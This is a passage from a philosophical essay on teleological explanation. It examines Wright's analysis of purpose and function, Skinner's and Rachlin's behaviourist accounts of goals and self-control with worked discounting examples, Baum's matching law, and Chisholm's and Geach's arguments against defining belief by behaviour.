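Larry Wright, in work of 1973 and 1976, weakened the condition from what the goal requires to what tends to bring it about. Koons (1998) treats Taylor and Wright as sharing a single account and finds Taylor's influence in most later ones. The chapter by Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, gives Wright's definition. An agent *S* does *B* for the sake of a goal *G* if and only if two things are true:

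1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because of this, that is, the fact that it tends to bring about *G* is what brings it about.

The river satisfies the first clause, since flowing downhill tends to take water to the sea. It fails the second, because the water would flow downhill even if that tended to take it somewhere else. The second clause is the more important part of the definition. It also removes the puzzle about the future, because a tendency can exist before any particular result, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

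Whether the cat satisfies the first clause depends on how we describe its behaviour, since waiting at mouseholes tends to result in catching mice even though waiting at this one does not. Wright needs the broader description, which seems the natural one because whatever led the cat to wait there presumably concerned mouseholes in general. The second clause requires that this tendency somehow led to the waiting. It might have done so through the cat's own earlier catches, through the survival of ancestors that waited, or through the cat's grasp of what waiting achieves. Wright's formula does not specify which, so biologists and behaviourists could both adopt it, but much of the explanation is still missing.

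Wright's formula counts some things as purposes that ordinarily wouldn't be. The philosopher Mark Bedau later described a stick that drifts down a stream, lodges against a rock and stays there because of the backwash it creates. This fits the formula, yet nobody would say that the stick's purpose is to create backwash. Ordinary judgement seems to require more than a causal loop. Lombrozo and Carey, in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, used Wright's analysis as the starting point for five experiments. Participants accepted an explanation by purpose only if the function had helped to bring about the thing being explained. Some rejected it even then, unless the process followed a general and predictable pattern, which the stick's accidental meeting with the rock does not.

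The formula is also too strict. An alchemist heats lead in order to make gold. Heating lead has no tendency to produce gold, so his action fails the first clause, however broadly we describe it. If we say instead that he acts because he believes heating lead has this tendency, we are explaining his action by his belief and no longer by an actual tendency.

### The heart and its noise

Wright gave a parallel formula for functions. The function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there, and *X* is there because it has that result. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The noise didn't contribute to this, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. Philosophers call this a selected, or etiological, function, because a history of selection determines it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits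 Wright's 1973 article with turning the whole debate towards this approach, and regards much later work as refining that article.

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins rejected the assumption that naming a thing's function explains why the thing is there. For him, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how blood circulates, but its noise also has a function if we want to explain how a doctor can detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope. A part can have a function of this kind whatever its history. A heart that formed by chance yesterday would have this function as soon as it pumped, though it would have no selected function.

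Only selected functions account naturally for failure. A malformed heart that has never pumped has no present role in circulation, but we call it defective because pumping is still what hearts are for. Teleological explanations have to allow for such errors, as Barandiaran and Rama insist in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. Similarly, the cat's waiting at the empty hole has the selected function of catching mice, even though it can't catch any there and may have some other present role or none.

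Something can have a present role without having a purpose. A geographer explaining how a beach keeps its width may assign a river the role of bringing down sand. This is a function in Cummins's sense, but the river does not flow in order to maintain the beach. Allen and Bekoff (1994), a philosopher and an ethologist, concluded that biology needs both notions, which seems right as long as nobody uses evidence for one as evidence for the other.

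Some philosophers prefer a position between the two. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes an account on which a function is a regular and reliable contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival. This excludes accidents without requiring a history of selection. For example, suppose someone with a headache goes to a pharmacy, and a bomb destroys their office while they are there. The headache has saved their life, but protecting people from bombs is not a function of headaches because they do not do so regularly or reliably.

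### Past effects in place of future ones

In "Selection by Consequences" (1981), Skinner explained behaviour by its past effects, whereas an explanation by purpose seems to appeal to a future one. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, a 2026 article, quotes his description of selection by consequences as "a causal mode found only in living things", or in machines made by living things. The first kind is natural selection, which works over generations, and the second is operant conditioning, which works within a lifetime.

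At the end of the nineteenth century, Skinner's predecessor Edward Thorndike shut cats in small boxes that opened when the cat pressed a bar or slid a latch, and rewarded them with release and a piece of fish. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) recounts that the time they took to escape generally declined from one trial to the next. Thorndike inferred that success had blindly and automatically "stamped in" the movements that came before it, and that the cats had not suddenly seen how the latch worked. Both he and Skinner thought that the relation between movement and outcome, rather than the cat, selected which movements were kept.

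On this account, the cat waits at the hole now because waiting at holes has produced mice before. The explanation holds even if no mouse comes, since it depends only on past mice, and it predicts that the cat will wait less if no mice appear. This is one of the routes that Wright's second clause leaves open. The account also excludes Bedau's stick, because the stick stays in place without the variation and repetition that selection requires.

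Running water deepens its channel, and a deeper channel draws more water, so past flow makes later flow along the same course more likely. Where rivulets compete for water on a muddy hillside, something rather like selection takes place. But the flow is reinforced by the deepening of the channel, which happens just as well when the river ends in a salt lake. Even a generous use of Skinner's idea therefore does not imply that the river has the purpose of reaching the sea. Skinner's restriction of selection to living things and their machines still needs an argument, however.

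Past effects explain an act least when it has no precedent. In Dennett's example, a man hands over his wallet the first time he is robbed. Past effects alone also cannot explain why a rat may stop pressing a lever once it has eaten its fill of the food it delivers. *The three principles of action* uses this test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

### Acts that happen because they should

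Rowland Stout, in *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), thinks philosophers appeal to beliefs and desires too soon, as most of them would in explaining the robbery victim's act. In his view, an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively rational, meaning what the agent really should do to achieve the end. He developed the thesis into a book, *Things That Happen Because They Should* (1996).

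In one of Stout's examples, Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. The reason given is a fact about Boris's finances, not a state of his mind. The usual view, which Stout finds in Hume and Donald Davidson, is that this is shorthand, and that Boris's belief that he could not afford the jacket really explains the return. One argument for this view is that Boris would still have returned the jacket if he had misread his bank statement and could in fact afford it, so his belief seems to explain the return in both cases.

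Stout accepts that beliefs can cause actions, but he rejects the claim that every explanation by outside facts has an explanation by beliefs at its core. He argues that having an intention depends on how a person would act in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations. If so, we must be able to recognise purposeful activity before we can attribute intentions, and cannot use intentions to define it. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think infants interpret actions in roughly this way, from the goal and the physical situation alone.

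A river's behaviour behind a low rise shows that it does not adapt its course to what it should do to reach the sea. The cat is again the harder case, because a cat that wants a mouse should not be sitting at an empty hole. Stout allows for processes that only partly follow what is rational. The cat may be responding to the smell of mice, which lingers after they have left, and it would then be waiting where it should wait if the smell meant a mouse. To describe its mistake, we have to specify what it responds to and what it misses, which comes close to saying that the cat takes the hole to be occupied. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to do without beliefs altogether, but not for Stout, because he means to explain beliefs in terms of purposeful activity.

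### Whether operants have purposes

Skinner called operant behaviour "essentially the field of purpose", though Lazzeri observes that he tended to avoid talking about purposes. In 1986 he compared his treatment of purpose with how the theory of evolution treats another kind of purpose. The comparison leaves open whether selection explains purpose or replaces it, because people interpret Darwin both ways.

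Jon Ringen, in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), found that Charles Taylor's analysis gave Skinner's claim some limited support. Porpora replied in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology* (1980) that conditioning is not a teleological explanation, and that it tacitly assumes a capacity for purposeful action that makes the principle of conditioning superfluous. An objection like this might start from a rat that has learned to press a lever with its right paw, and may use the left if the right is sore. Behaviourists count both movements as one operant, but this does not explain why rewarding one should strengthen the other, which the rat has never made, unless the rat can already do whatever gets the lever down.

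This seriously challenges any theory in which reinforcement acts on particular movements. Reinforcement still has a role, though, because a rat that can press levers in several ways must learn that pressing this one brings food. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, a 1985 paper, defended Ringen's claim, arguing that Wright's analysis easily accommodates certain counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. It added that the way we ordinarily judge some of these cases suggests that we tie goals closely to belief and desire. If so, satisfying Wright's formula may not be enough for having a goal in the everyday sense.

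Behaviour analysts have also disagreed over whether to use such language. In *Teleology and teleonomy in behavior analysis*, Hayne Reese (1994) argued that a teleological statement places the purpose after the behaviour, whereas behaviour analysis places it before, in the history of consequences. That history may leave a physiological or mental trace, but the trace also comes before the present act. Reese also considered "teleonomic", a word Colin Pittendrigh introduced into biology in 1958 (Dresow and Love trace its history in *Teleonomy*, 2023). Reese thought the word unsuitable if it implied a genetic programme, since reinforcement works on individuals in their own lifetimes. He concluded that both terms are useless to behaviour analysts and can mislead them, although "purpose" can be useful if nobody treats it as a thing.

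In *Teleological Properties of Operant Behavior*, Lazzeri and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about teleological language. They combine selection by consequences with a theory of functions derived from Wright's, and argue that operants literally have functions and goals. They maintain that talking about goals does not imply that the future causes behaviour or rule out a causal explanation, but does imply a contrast between what a behaviour is for and what it achieves by accident. They also try to extend the account to creative and novel acts, using research on how reinforcement can maintain variability and how trained responses combine into new ones.

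Much of this disagreement is about the definition of "teleological". Both sides trace present behaviour to past consequences. Reese withholds the word because those consequences came before the behaviour, while on Wright's analysis an explanation can be teleological without any cause in the future. Lazzeri and colleagues have the better case, because the contrast with accidents helps to explain behaviour. Suppose a lever delivers food only after a 20-second pause, and a rat presses it at 17 seconds and gets nothing. The result alone would not distinguish this press from a nudge of the lever while the rat was grooming, but the history does, because the press belongs to a class of behaviour that food has maintained and the nudge does not. Reese's warning still applies to anyone who explains a press by saying "it pressed to get food" without knowing whether pressing has ever produced any.

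### Purposes with and without minds

*The Five Marks of the Mental* defends the view that teleology is a mark of the mental, because conscious behaviour is essentially goal-directed and natural processes are not. On this view, hearts and torpedoes have purposes only figuratively. That is too restrictive for at least one sense of "purpose". Hearts are there because of what they do, and this is literally true whether or not anyone has thought about it. Neither selection nor feedback needs a mind, although when a goal's object is absent, feedback can use the goal only if something in the system stands in for the object. Wright's formula does not require a mind, but a mind can be what connects the tendency to the act. Stout's account starts without a mind and introduces beliefs later, while Taylor's needs the agent's point of view as soon as the agent is mistaken.

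Castelfranchi distinguishes functions that behaviour serves without the agent representing them from goals that the agent represents and that regulate what it does. The cat may well have both, but we can't tell by watching it wait. The alchemist is easier to judge. Unlike a cat that has caught mice before, he has no past success to explain his work, since no one has ever made gold by heating lead, and he has no objective reason to do it. A behaviourist can point to the books he has read, the instructions he has followed and the patrons who have paid him. These may explain why he lights the furnace, but they explain less well why he throws away one grey lump after another and would stop at a yellow one, unless they have left him with some standard for what he is looking for. Many psychologists would call that standard a representation of the goal. Rachlin would look for the purpose in the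 years of overt behaviour that include tonight's work at the furnace.

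## Mental terms as names for long patterns of behaviour

For Rachlin, the alchemist's desire for gold is the pattern formed by everything he does to get it, including his nights at the furnace, rather than a state that sends him there. Rachlin called this view teleological behaviourism in 1992. It has never had many adherents. In *About Teleological Behaviorism*, Rachlin (2013) admitted that there were many misconceptions about it, and took the blame because very few other people publicly professed it.

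He restated the view in a chapter of the 2021 volume that Zilio and Carrara edited. He identifies a mental state with a long pattern of behaviour, which other people could in principle observe, whereas some philosophers identify it with a brain process. He adds that the pattern is the final cause of the acts that make it up. These two claims need separate defences, because "generous" might name a long run of gifts without explaining any of them.

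Rachlin illustrates the first claim by describing how a five-year-old asked him his favourite colour. He answered "red", but his wife of 57 years pointed out that his trousers, shirts and underwear were green. Rachlin concludes that she was right. Most psychologists would agree that the wardrobe is better evidence than the answer. But for Rachlin, preferring green consists in choosing green things over the years, so the wardrobe isn't evidence of a preference that lies somewhere else. The pattern would have to include what a person buys for himself, since a man whose employer makes him wear grey need not like grey.

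### Acts inside larger acts

Rachlin distinguishes two kinds of final cause. A narrow final cause is a separate event that follows the act, as when someone puts a dollar in a machine to get a chocolate bar. It corresponds to what other behaviourists call reinforcement. A wide final cause is a larger activity that contains the act, as when a dancer takes a step because she is doing a particular dance.

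Wide final causes can nest inside one another. Rachlin imagines a short film clip in which a man swings a hammer, perhaps at somebody's head. A longer clip shows that he is hammering a nail. As the film goes on, we see that he is joining two pieces of wood, laying a floor, building a house, sheltering his family and supporting them. If we could watch nearly his whole life, we might see that he was being a good person. Each longer activity explains why he does the shorter one. An act can also belong to several patterns at once, as when someone crosses the street to shop, to get some exercise and to visit a friend.

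The links in this chain are of different kinds. Laying a floor is part of building a house, but sheltering a family is something the finished house does, and "being a good person" is a judgement on someone's behaviour as a whole. Rachlin's theory of mental terms needs the part-whole relation, because it treats hoping or intending as a pattern of behaviour to which a particular act belongs. But the later links rely partly on the relation between an act and its results.

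The film does show why a psychologist might want a longer record of the man instead of a closer look at him. His muscles could move in the same way whether he was building a house or a stage set. Rachlin leaves the mechanisms that move those muscles to neuroscience. He advises psychologists who are puzzled by a person's behaviour to look further back in that person's history and, if that fails, in the history of the species.

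### Between Skinner and Ryle

Skinner also explained behaviour by its history, but he stressed consequences that follow soon after an act. This makes it hard to explain why a smoker refuses a cigarette, since refusing brings her nothing pleasant and her health tomorrow will be much the same either way. A follower of Skinner would look for some nearer consequence, such as a friend's approval. Rachlin says that the refusal belongs to a longer pattern, such as a year without smoking, and that the consequences of the whole pattern maintain it. In a commentary in the 2021 volume, Lazzeri doubts that the two men differ so sharply. He thinks Skinner would have accepted a unit of behaviour of any length if it varied in an orderly way with its conditions, but he grants that Skinner's followers may have preferred short units in practice.

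Rachlin's view is also close to that of Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he read as an engineering student. Ryle took many mental terms to name dispositions, which someone can have without exercising them, as a person can know French while asleep. Suppose a neighbour tells a woman that there is a spare key under the flowerpot, and she never gets locked out. Ryle would say she believes it, since she would look there if she needed to, but on Rachlin's account there is hardly any behaviour for the word "believes" to name, beyond a nod. Rachlin says that an intention which never shows in overt behaviour is at most "potential or aborted".

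Rachlin explains his position with a roulette wheel. A casino owner who wants to know whether an old wheel is fair can send it to a workshop, where technicians check its balance and the height of the barriers between the holes. Or he can go through the casino's videos and count how often the ball has landed in each of the 38 holes. Rachlin argues that the second method measures the probabilities themselves, because they are features of the wheel's behaviour. In his view, we should no more expect to find them inside the wheel than to find a parabola inside a baseball, and we should likewise look for a man's intentions in what he has said and done.

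But if a new wheel is spun once and stops at 17, its record gives 17 a frequency of one and every other number a frequency of zero, and no gambler would bet on that basis. We call a wheel fair if it would produce roughly equal frequencies when spun many times. Rachlin seems to accept something like this for intentions, because he defines the strength of an intention as the likelihood that the person will carry it out, and treats past behaviour as a way of measuring that likelihood. This view is more plausible, but it is close to Ryle's. It lets us say that the woman has her belief about the key, but only by accepting that a mental term can apply to someone whose behaviour has not yet formed the relevant pattern.

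### Self-control

Rachlin's laboratory work was largely about self-control, the topic on which his theory is most closely connected to experiments. He describes self-control as a conflict between an act that is worth more now and a pattern that is worth more in the long run, whereas people often describe it as a struggle between willpower and an impulse, or between higher and lower parts of the brain. An alcoholic may prefer drinking to abstaining every evening and still prefer a year of moderate drinking to a year of heavy drinking.

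Delay makes the conflict worse. A common formula for the present value of a delayed reward is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* measures how steeply this person or animal discounts delayed rewards. Let *k* be 0.2 per day, and offer someone 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in ten days. The 50 dollars are worth 50, but the 100 are worth only 100/3, or 33.3, so the person takes the smaller sum. Now add 20 days to both delays. The 50 dollars are worth 50/5, or 10, while the 100 are worth 100/7, or 14.3, and the person prefers to wait for the larger sum.

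Only the person's distance in time from the two rewards has changed. With these numbers, the preference reverses five days before the smaller reward is due. If people discounted at a constant rate, like a bank charging compound interest, the extra 20 days would shrink both values in the same proportion and the preference would stay the same. The curved formula therefore describes someone who sincerely prefers to save but spends as payday approaches.

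A person who can foresee the reversal can act before it happens. In the 1960s George Ainslie, then a medical student, asked Rachlin for help with an experiment on this point. Early on, their pigeons could peck a key that would later remove the smaller, sooner reward. As Ainslie had predicted, the birds pecked it and so committed themselves to waiting. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* treats a student's walk to the library in the same way, since it takes the student away from friends and television before they become tempting.

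The formula does not by itself favour Rachlin's theory of mind, because the choices are the same whether or not *V* is a neural state. A neuroscientist could treat *V* as a quantity that the brain computes, while Rachlin says that it describes a person's choices over time and that treating it as a neural state is a mistake. His more distinctive suggestion is that people who have no way to remove a temptation in advance can still behave consistently if they choose whole patterns of behaviour instead of single acts.

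### Thirty-one pecks

Siegel and Rachlin (1995), in *Soft commitment*, tested something like this with four hungry pigeons. One key gave 2.5 seconds of access to grain after a half-second delay, and the other gave 4.5 seconds of access after a 3.5-second delay. When a single peck determined the reward, the birds preferred the smaller, sooner one. The experimenters then required 31 pecks, of which only the last determined the reward. The birds could distribute the first 30 between the two keys in any way. They now got the larger reward much more often, by continuing to peck its key.

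The discounting formula predicts part of this, because 30 pecks take time and so add the same delay to both rewards. Suppose that *k* is 1 per second and that the 30 pecks take 15 seconds. With a single peck, the smaller reward is worth 2.5/1.5, or 1.67, and the larger 4.5/4.5, or 1. At the first of 31 pecks, the values are 2.5/16.5, or 0.15, and 4.5/19.5, or 0.23, so the bird should start on the key for the larger reward.

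On these figures, though, the bird should switch keys before it finishes, because the smaller reward becomes the more valuable one when 2.25 seconds remain before the final peck. Other values of *k* move this point, but it falls within the last 3.25 seconds for any value that fits the birds' original preference. By the thirty-first peck, the bird faces exactly the choice it faced when one peck was enough. Nothing prevents it from changing keys, which is why Siegel and Rachlin called the commitment "soft". If the formula is applied afresh at each peck, it explains why the birds begin on the better key but not why they finish there.

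The experiment is good evidence that a run of pecks can form a unit, in which earlier pecks affect later ones beyond any effect of the rewards' value. It is weaker evidence about why this happens. Changing keys may take effort, or pecking a key may simply make another peck on it more likely. In either case, the birds might also have persisted on a key that led to the worse reward, which we would hardly call self-control.

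The results also leave open what "self-control" names. Rachlin could apply it to the run of 31 pecks, and a cognitive psychologist to a plan the bird forms at the start and remembers, since both descriptions fit the same pecks. The experiment does support his advice about behaviour. In the 2021 chapter he reports that people, too, show more self-control and cooperate more in repeated games that make them choose several moves at once. He recommends against deciding about desserts, drinks and donations case by case, because the single case nearly always favours having the dessert and keeping the money.

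### How much behaviour makes an intention

In another of Rachlin's examples, John has been courting Mary, who wonders whether he is serious. Rachlin tells her to study what John does and says to her and to others, since his intentions consist of this behaviour. John believes he will leave as soon as he has seduced her. If he knows this, he knows it from having seen more of his own behaviour than Mary has, not from looking inside his head. His twin sister Jane may know better than either of them, and tell him he will never leave.

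Rachlin can reasonably decline to say how long John must behave this way before he is in love. "Love" is a vague word, so a theory of it can have a vague boundary. Ordinary people hesitate to call it love in the first week. Similarly, we don't know how many notes someone must play before they are playing Beethoven's Fifth.

Beliefs are harder to treat as long patterns of behaviour because they can begin suddenly. A driver hears on the radio that the bridge is closed and turns round at once. Rachlin could say that the turn is part of a years-long pattern of acting on traffic reports. But another driver with the same history might have turned at that moment because she had left her purse at home. The two drivers differ in what they do next, as one heads for the tunnel and the other goes home, or in what they would have done if someone had stopped them and asked.

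Rachlin accepts that later behaviour can settle what someone's earlier state was. He says that a drinker who has often promised to stop, but has never managed it for long, has only a weak intention to stop, unless future events prove that it was strong. Imagine two such men who have behaved alike for years. On Tuesday both pour their whisky down the sink. On Wednesday a bus kills the first, while the second stays sober for the rest of his life. By Rachlin's test, the second man had a strong intention on Tuesday, but nothing will ever show that the first man had one. Yet whatever explains why they poured away the whisky must already have been true on Tuesday. It is more natural to say that both men may have had a strong intention, and that the first died before we could find out whether he did.

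Rachlin's test works better as a rule for judging evidence. He points out that friends may praise an obese woman for saying she will join a weight-loss programme, and again when she joins, and that this can make her talk about losing weight more often without making her more likely to lose it. A psychologist who measured her resolve by how warmly she expressed it would therefore be measuring the effects of praise.

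### A sum done in the head

Some mental events last only a second or two and don't show in overt behaviour. Rachlin doesn't deny that people talk silently to themselves, but he compares a person who does so to a clock whose mechanism is disconnected from its hands. He calls silent speech thinking only once it affects how the person deals with the world. Lazzeri rejects this part of the theory, although he agrees with Rachlin that mental terms belong in a science of behaviour.

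Lazzeri's main example in the 2021 volume is again a man working out the cost of a trip in his head. The man had to learn arithmetic, and other people had to reinforce his correct answers. Doing the sum silently serves the same purpose as doing it on paper and may be just as accurate. Lazzeri therefore counts both as operant behaviour, and thinks that what kind of act something is doesn't depend on how easily others can observe it. He adds that some sensations, such as a dry throat, occur at a particular moment and in a particular part of the body, which no pattern of public behaviour does.

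In his reply, Rachlin recalls a group of thirsty rats in Skinner's laboratory. Each had to press a lever for water while the experimenters gradually raised the force required to about twice the rat's weight. Some rats warmed up with a few light presses and then pressed hard. Others climbed the wire wall, gripped the lever and tried to walk downwards. These differences in style did not matter, because the time each rat took to press depended on the required force in the same general way. Rachlin thinks it matters just as little whether the man calculates with an abacus, his fingers or his head. A behaviourist wants to know why he calculates, and can leave how he does it to neuroscience.

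This reply helps Lazzeri more than Rachlin. The rats' different styles were all ways of pressing the lever, and by the same reasoning the silent sum and the sum on the abacus are both ways of calculating. The method may also affect overt behaviour. If someone starts reading out telephone numbers, the man calculating in his head will probably make more mistakes than the man with the abacus. An account of why they are calculating does not explain that difference.

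Rachlin also argues that reinforcement makes no sense inside the body, because people who could reinforce their own behaviour internally would have no reason to wait for the behaviour before enjoying the reward. But Lazzeri's traveller doesn't need an internal reward, because good estimates lead to trips he can afford. Rachlin's evolutionary argument is that selection acts on whole organisms, and that hearts evolve only through their effect on an animal's survival. That is true, but biologists still say that the heart has its own function. Similarly, external consequences could maintain a silent calculation through the overt acts that depend on it.

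But the telephone might ring just as the man finishes the sum, and he might forget the answer before it affects anything he does. Rachlin can call this an idling mechanism and not a thought, but the man did work out what the trip would cost, and most people call that thinking. Rachlin departs from ordinary usage because a science needs terms that observers can check. Lazzeri's proposal meets much of that need, since an observer can check whether someone has learned arithmetic and can ask him for the answer before he forgets it.

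### Whether a whole can explain its parts

Rachlin's second claim, that patterns cause the acts in them, faces an objection from William Baum, a behaviourist who agrees with him about a great deal. Baum argues that if a stone's acceleration is an instance of gravity, it is a mistake to say that the stone accelerates because of gravity. In the same way, a rat does not press a lever because it knows that food will follow, since at best its pressing is its knowing. The argument applies to Rachlin's patterns too, because if each hammer blow is part of building the house, building the house can't be a separate thing that causes the blows.

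Rachlin would answer that he was offering a final cause, not an efficient one, and never meant "produces". Wholes can be informative in that sense. Someone who learns that the pianist is playing a particular sonata can predict the next note and recognise a wrong one. Rachlin also quotes Max Planck, who observed that physicists can start from a definite goal and deduce the process that leads to it, as when they find the path of a ray of light by assuming that it takes the least time. But physicists can usually derive the same path from what happens at each point along the way. The example shows that explanations by final states can be as exact as any others, but it doesn't show that they identify an additional cause.

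The difficulty is greater when the whole pattern is never completed. Suppose the man with the hammer dies before he has finished the floor. He was still building a house, but no completed house-building exists to explain what he did. If Rachlin appeals instead to the part of the pattern that did occur, it may fit more than one whole. A man building a stage set might have made the same movements up to that point. The two builders differ in the drawings they were following, the agreements they had made and what they would have done next. All of this was already in place when they swung their hammers, and some of it was probably in their heads.

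Past patterns offer a better explanation. Rachlin proposes that the environment selects patterns of behaviour much as natural selection might favour groups of organisms. If a man's earlier projects went well when he finished them and badly when he gave up halfway, the consequences of whole projects help to explain why he hammers now. This explanation works, but its causes came before the act. *Alternatives to radical behaviorism* (1995) recommended this approach as a less drastic way to defend Rachlin's idea of an order in the relations between organisms and their environment. On this approach, the principles of operant behaviour link distant efficient causes to present acts. Lazzeri also recommends it, noting that biologists do without a separate category of final causes and that an account based on past selection covers both lungs and lever presses, which Rachlin's does not.

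It therefore seems best to use the nested patterns to describe which acts go together, and to look for causes in what shaped those patterns. Rachlin would lose little of practical value. He could still say that the man is hammering in order to shelter his family, and advise smokers to decide about a whole year rather than a single evening.

### The man's own view of his house

Suppose the man finishes the house but, because of a mistake in the map, has built it on a neighbour's land. We still say that he spent two years building a home for his family, because that is what he took himself to be doing, even though his behaviour, judged by its results, provided shelter for his neighbour. Cases like this strengthen Lacey's objection about the agent's own point of view.

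Rachlin can point to more behaviour. The man registered the address as his own, chose a bedroom for his daughter and would be appalled by a letter from the neighbour's lawyer. These facts support one description of the pattern over the other, but we choose them, and see how they fit together, by asking how things looked to him. They also show what he believes only if we assume something about what he wants, since a swindler who wanted the land might do all of these things without believing it was his. Lacey's objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that mental terms merely name patterns that anyone can observe. It does not show that the man's perspective is anything beyond his behaviour and dispositions.

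Leiber (1997), in *Psychology without brains*, was much harsher. He called the theory "a dubious melange" and reminded Rachlin that modern science had abandoned final causes. He allowed that biologists sometimes speak of purposes as a first step, because natural selection makes organisms look designed. But he thought such talk much less appropriate for human beings, who are as much artificial as natural. This last argument is odd, because the purposes of artificial things such as spoons and locks are the least controversial.

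Leiber also suggested, more usefully, that Rachlin's view, so far as it made sense, amounted to Dennett's way of treating people as rational, or to the everyday stories we tell about one another. The practice can look the same, since Rachlin, Dennett and Mary's friends would all consult John's behaviour to find out whether he was serious. But Dennett asks which beliefs and desires would make John's behaviour predictable, whereas Rachlin says the beliefs and desires are nothing more than that behaviour. In *Philosophical behaviorism*, a review of Rowland Stout's book on action, Rachlin welcomed Stout as a philosopher who understood belief and desire almost as Rachlin did, through the way overt behaviour and its consequences interact over time.

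### Long patterns without mental words

Baum shares Rachlin's preference for long stretches of behaviour. They had neighbouring desks as graduate students at Harvard in the early 1960s, and Rachlin recalls that they argued to the point of screaming. In *Baum's Private Thoughts*, Rachlin (2011) found Baum's case against private events "utterly convincing" and attributed their agreement to a common history of reinforcement and punishment.

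Their teacher Richard Herrnstein had given them a model of how to study extended behaviour. In 1961 he reported that a pigeon with two keys divides its pecks in proportion to the food that each key yields. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates of pecking and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the rates of food, then

*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *r*₁ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂).

According to the "matching law", a bird that gets 40 helpings of food an hour from the left key and 20 from the right should make two thirds of its pecks on the left. The law relates rates over many minutes, regardless of what follows any particular peck. Baum has since generalised it to how animals and people divide all their time among activities, each of which contains shorter ones. An hour of tennis, for example, consists of serving, returning the ball, keeping score and talking to the opponent. Baum used to call this view "molar", meaning that it deals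 with large units, but now prefers "multiscale" because some people assumed that it did not cover short activities.

His best argument for it concerns two ways of delivering food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of pecks, while on an interval schedule it comes for the first peck after some time has passed. Pigeons peck extremely fast on ratio schedules and only moderately fast on interval schedules. Behaviourists who look only at what immediately follows a peck explain the difference by saying that on an interval schedule, the longer the bird waits, the more likely its next peck is to bring food, so food tends to reinforce long pauses.

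Baum replies that the pauses should then grow until every peck produces food, leaving the birds pecking very slowly, which they do not. The theory also doesn't explain the very high rate on a ratio schedule, where the length of a pause doesn't affect whether the next peck produces food. The results make sense over longer periods, because faster pecking always brings more food per hour on a ratio schedule but soon stops making much difference on an interval schedule. This explanation isn't available over shorter periods, and stating it doesn't require mental terms.

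When Jane tells her husband that she is tired and wants to go home, Baum thinks she says it because of a long history with such remarks and their effects, such as getting away from dull parties, and not to report a private state. He thinks that citing beliefs and intentions as inner causes hinders a science of behaviour. Rachlin also denies that beliefs and intentions are inside the person, but he argues that people care about love, memory and imagination, and that psychologists who abandon these words will leave the subject to others. In *Our Overt Behavior Makes Us Human* (2012), he even keeps the concept of consciousness, though he excludes from science the question of what consciousness feels like.

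One of Baum's examples suggests what mental words might add. Tom, who is divorced, declines an invitation to his son's wedding because his ex-wife will be there. Declining brings no immediate reward, and Baum explains it as part of an extended pattern in which Tom stays away from places where he might meet her. Rachlin could accept this explanation and add that Tom doesn't want to see her. Suppose his son then calls back to say that she has flu and won't be coming. Baum could predict that Tom will accept, given enough information about how Tom has responded to such news before. A friend could make the same prediction knowing only that Tom wants to see his son married and can't bear to be in a room with his ex-wife.

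## Belief and desire as useful descriptions

The friend who expects Tom to accept the invitation is relying on what Tom believes as well as what Tom wants. If Tom suspected that his son had invented the flu to get him to the wedding, he would stay at home. In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used the fact that behaviour depends on both belief and desire to argue against defining a belief by the behaviour it leads to.

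Suppose two women look out of the window and see that it is raining. One dislikes getting wet and takes an umbrella. The other enjoys it and leaves hers at home, just as she would if she believed it was dry. Believing that it is raining therefore can't consist in taking an umbrella. If we define the belief as a disposition to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry, we still have to define wanting to stay dry, and the obvious definition is a disposition to take an umbrella if one believes it is raining. The desire for money, an example from an article by the philosopher George Bealer, raises the same problem, because it leads people to do what brings in money only if they believe that it will.

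Geach's own example, in *Mental Acts* (1957), was Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance. If Johnson had arrived early and waited for the shower, nobody could have recognised this as the behaviour of a man who expected rain unless they knew that he wanted to do penance.

Chisholm had published his version in "Sentences about Believing" (1955). One of the definitions he rejected was the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's, on which someone believes a thing if he acts in a way that will tend to satisfy his wants if it is true and won't if it is false. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm objects that people who have gone over Niagara Falls correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, and they wanted to survive. But going over the falls was not a good way to survive. The definition also leaves "wants" unexplained.

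### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm thought that expecting was among the simplest of these attitudes and the most likely to be definable in terms of behaviour. He suggested that someone expects an event if their body is in a state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt. A behaviourist could then explain "fulfil" in terms of reinforcement and "disrupt" in terms of surprise. This definition fits the dog at the door fairly well.

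The definition works less well for Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, his state is not fulfilled. If he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, it is fulfilled, although the expected event has not happened. We could add that Jones must recognise his aunt, but "recognise" is as much a mental word as "expect". He might also be at the railway station thinking it is the bus terminal, so that meeting her there surprises him. Each repair to the definition adds something that Jones perceives, believes or is looking for. Chisholm allowed that the simple expectancies of animals and infants might still be definable in this way, but a dog can also make mistakes, such as getting up for a neighbour's car.

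Chisholm was defending a thesis of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, that mental attitudes are directed at things that need not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could sit in a tub only if there was one. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. The "intentional" in Dennett's intentional stance has this meaning, so it covers all beliefs and desires, not just intentions.

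### Defining them together

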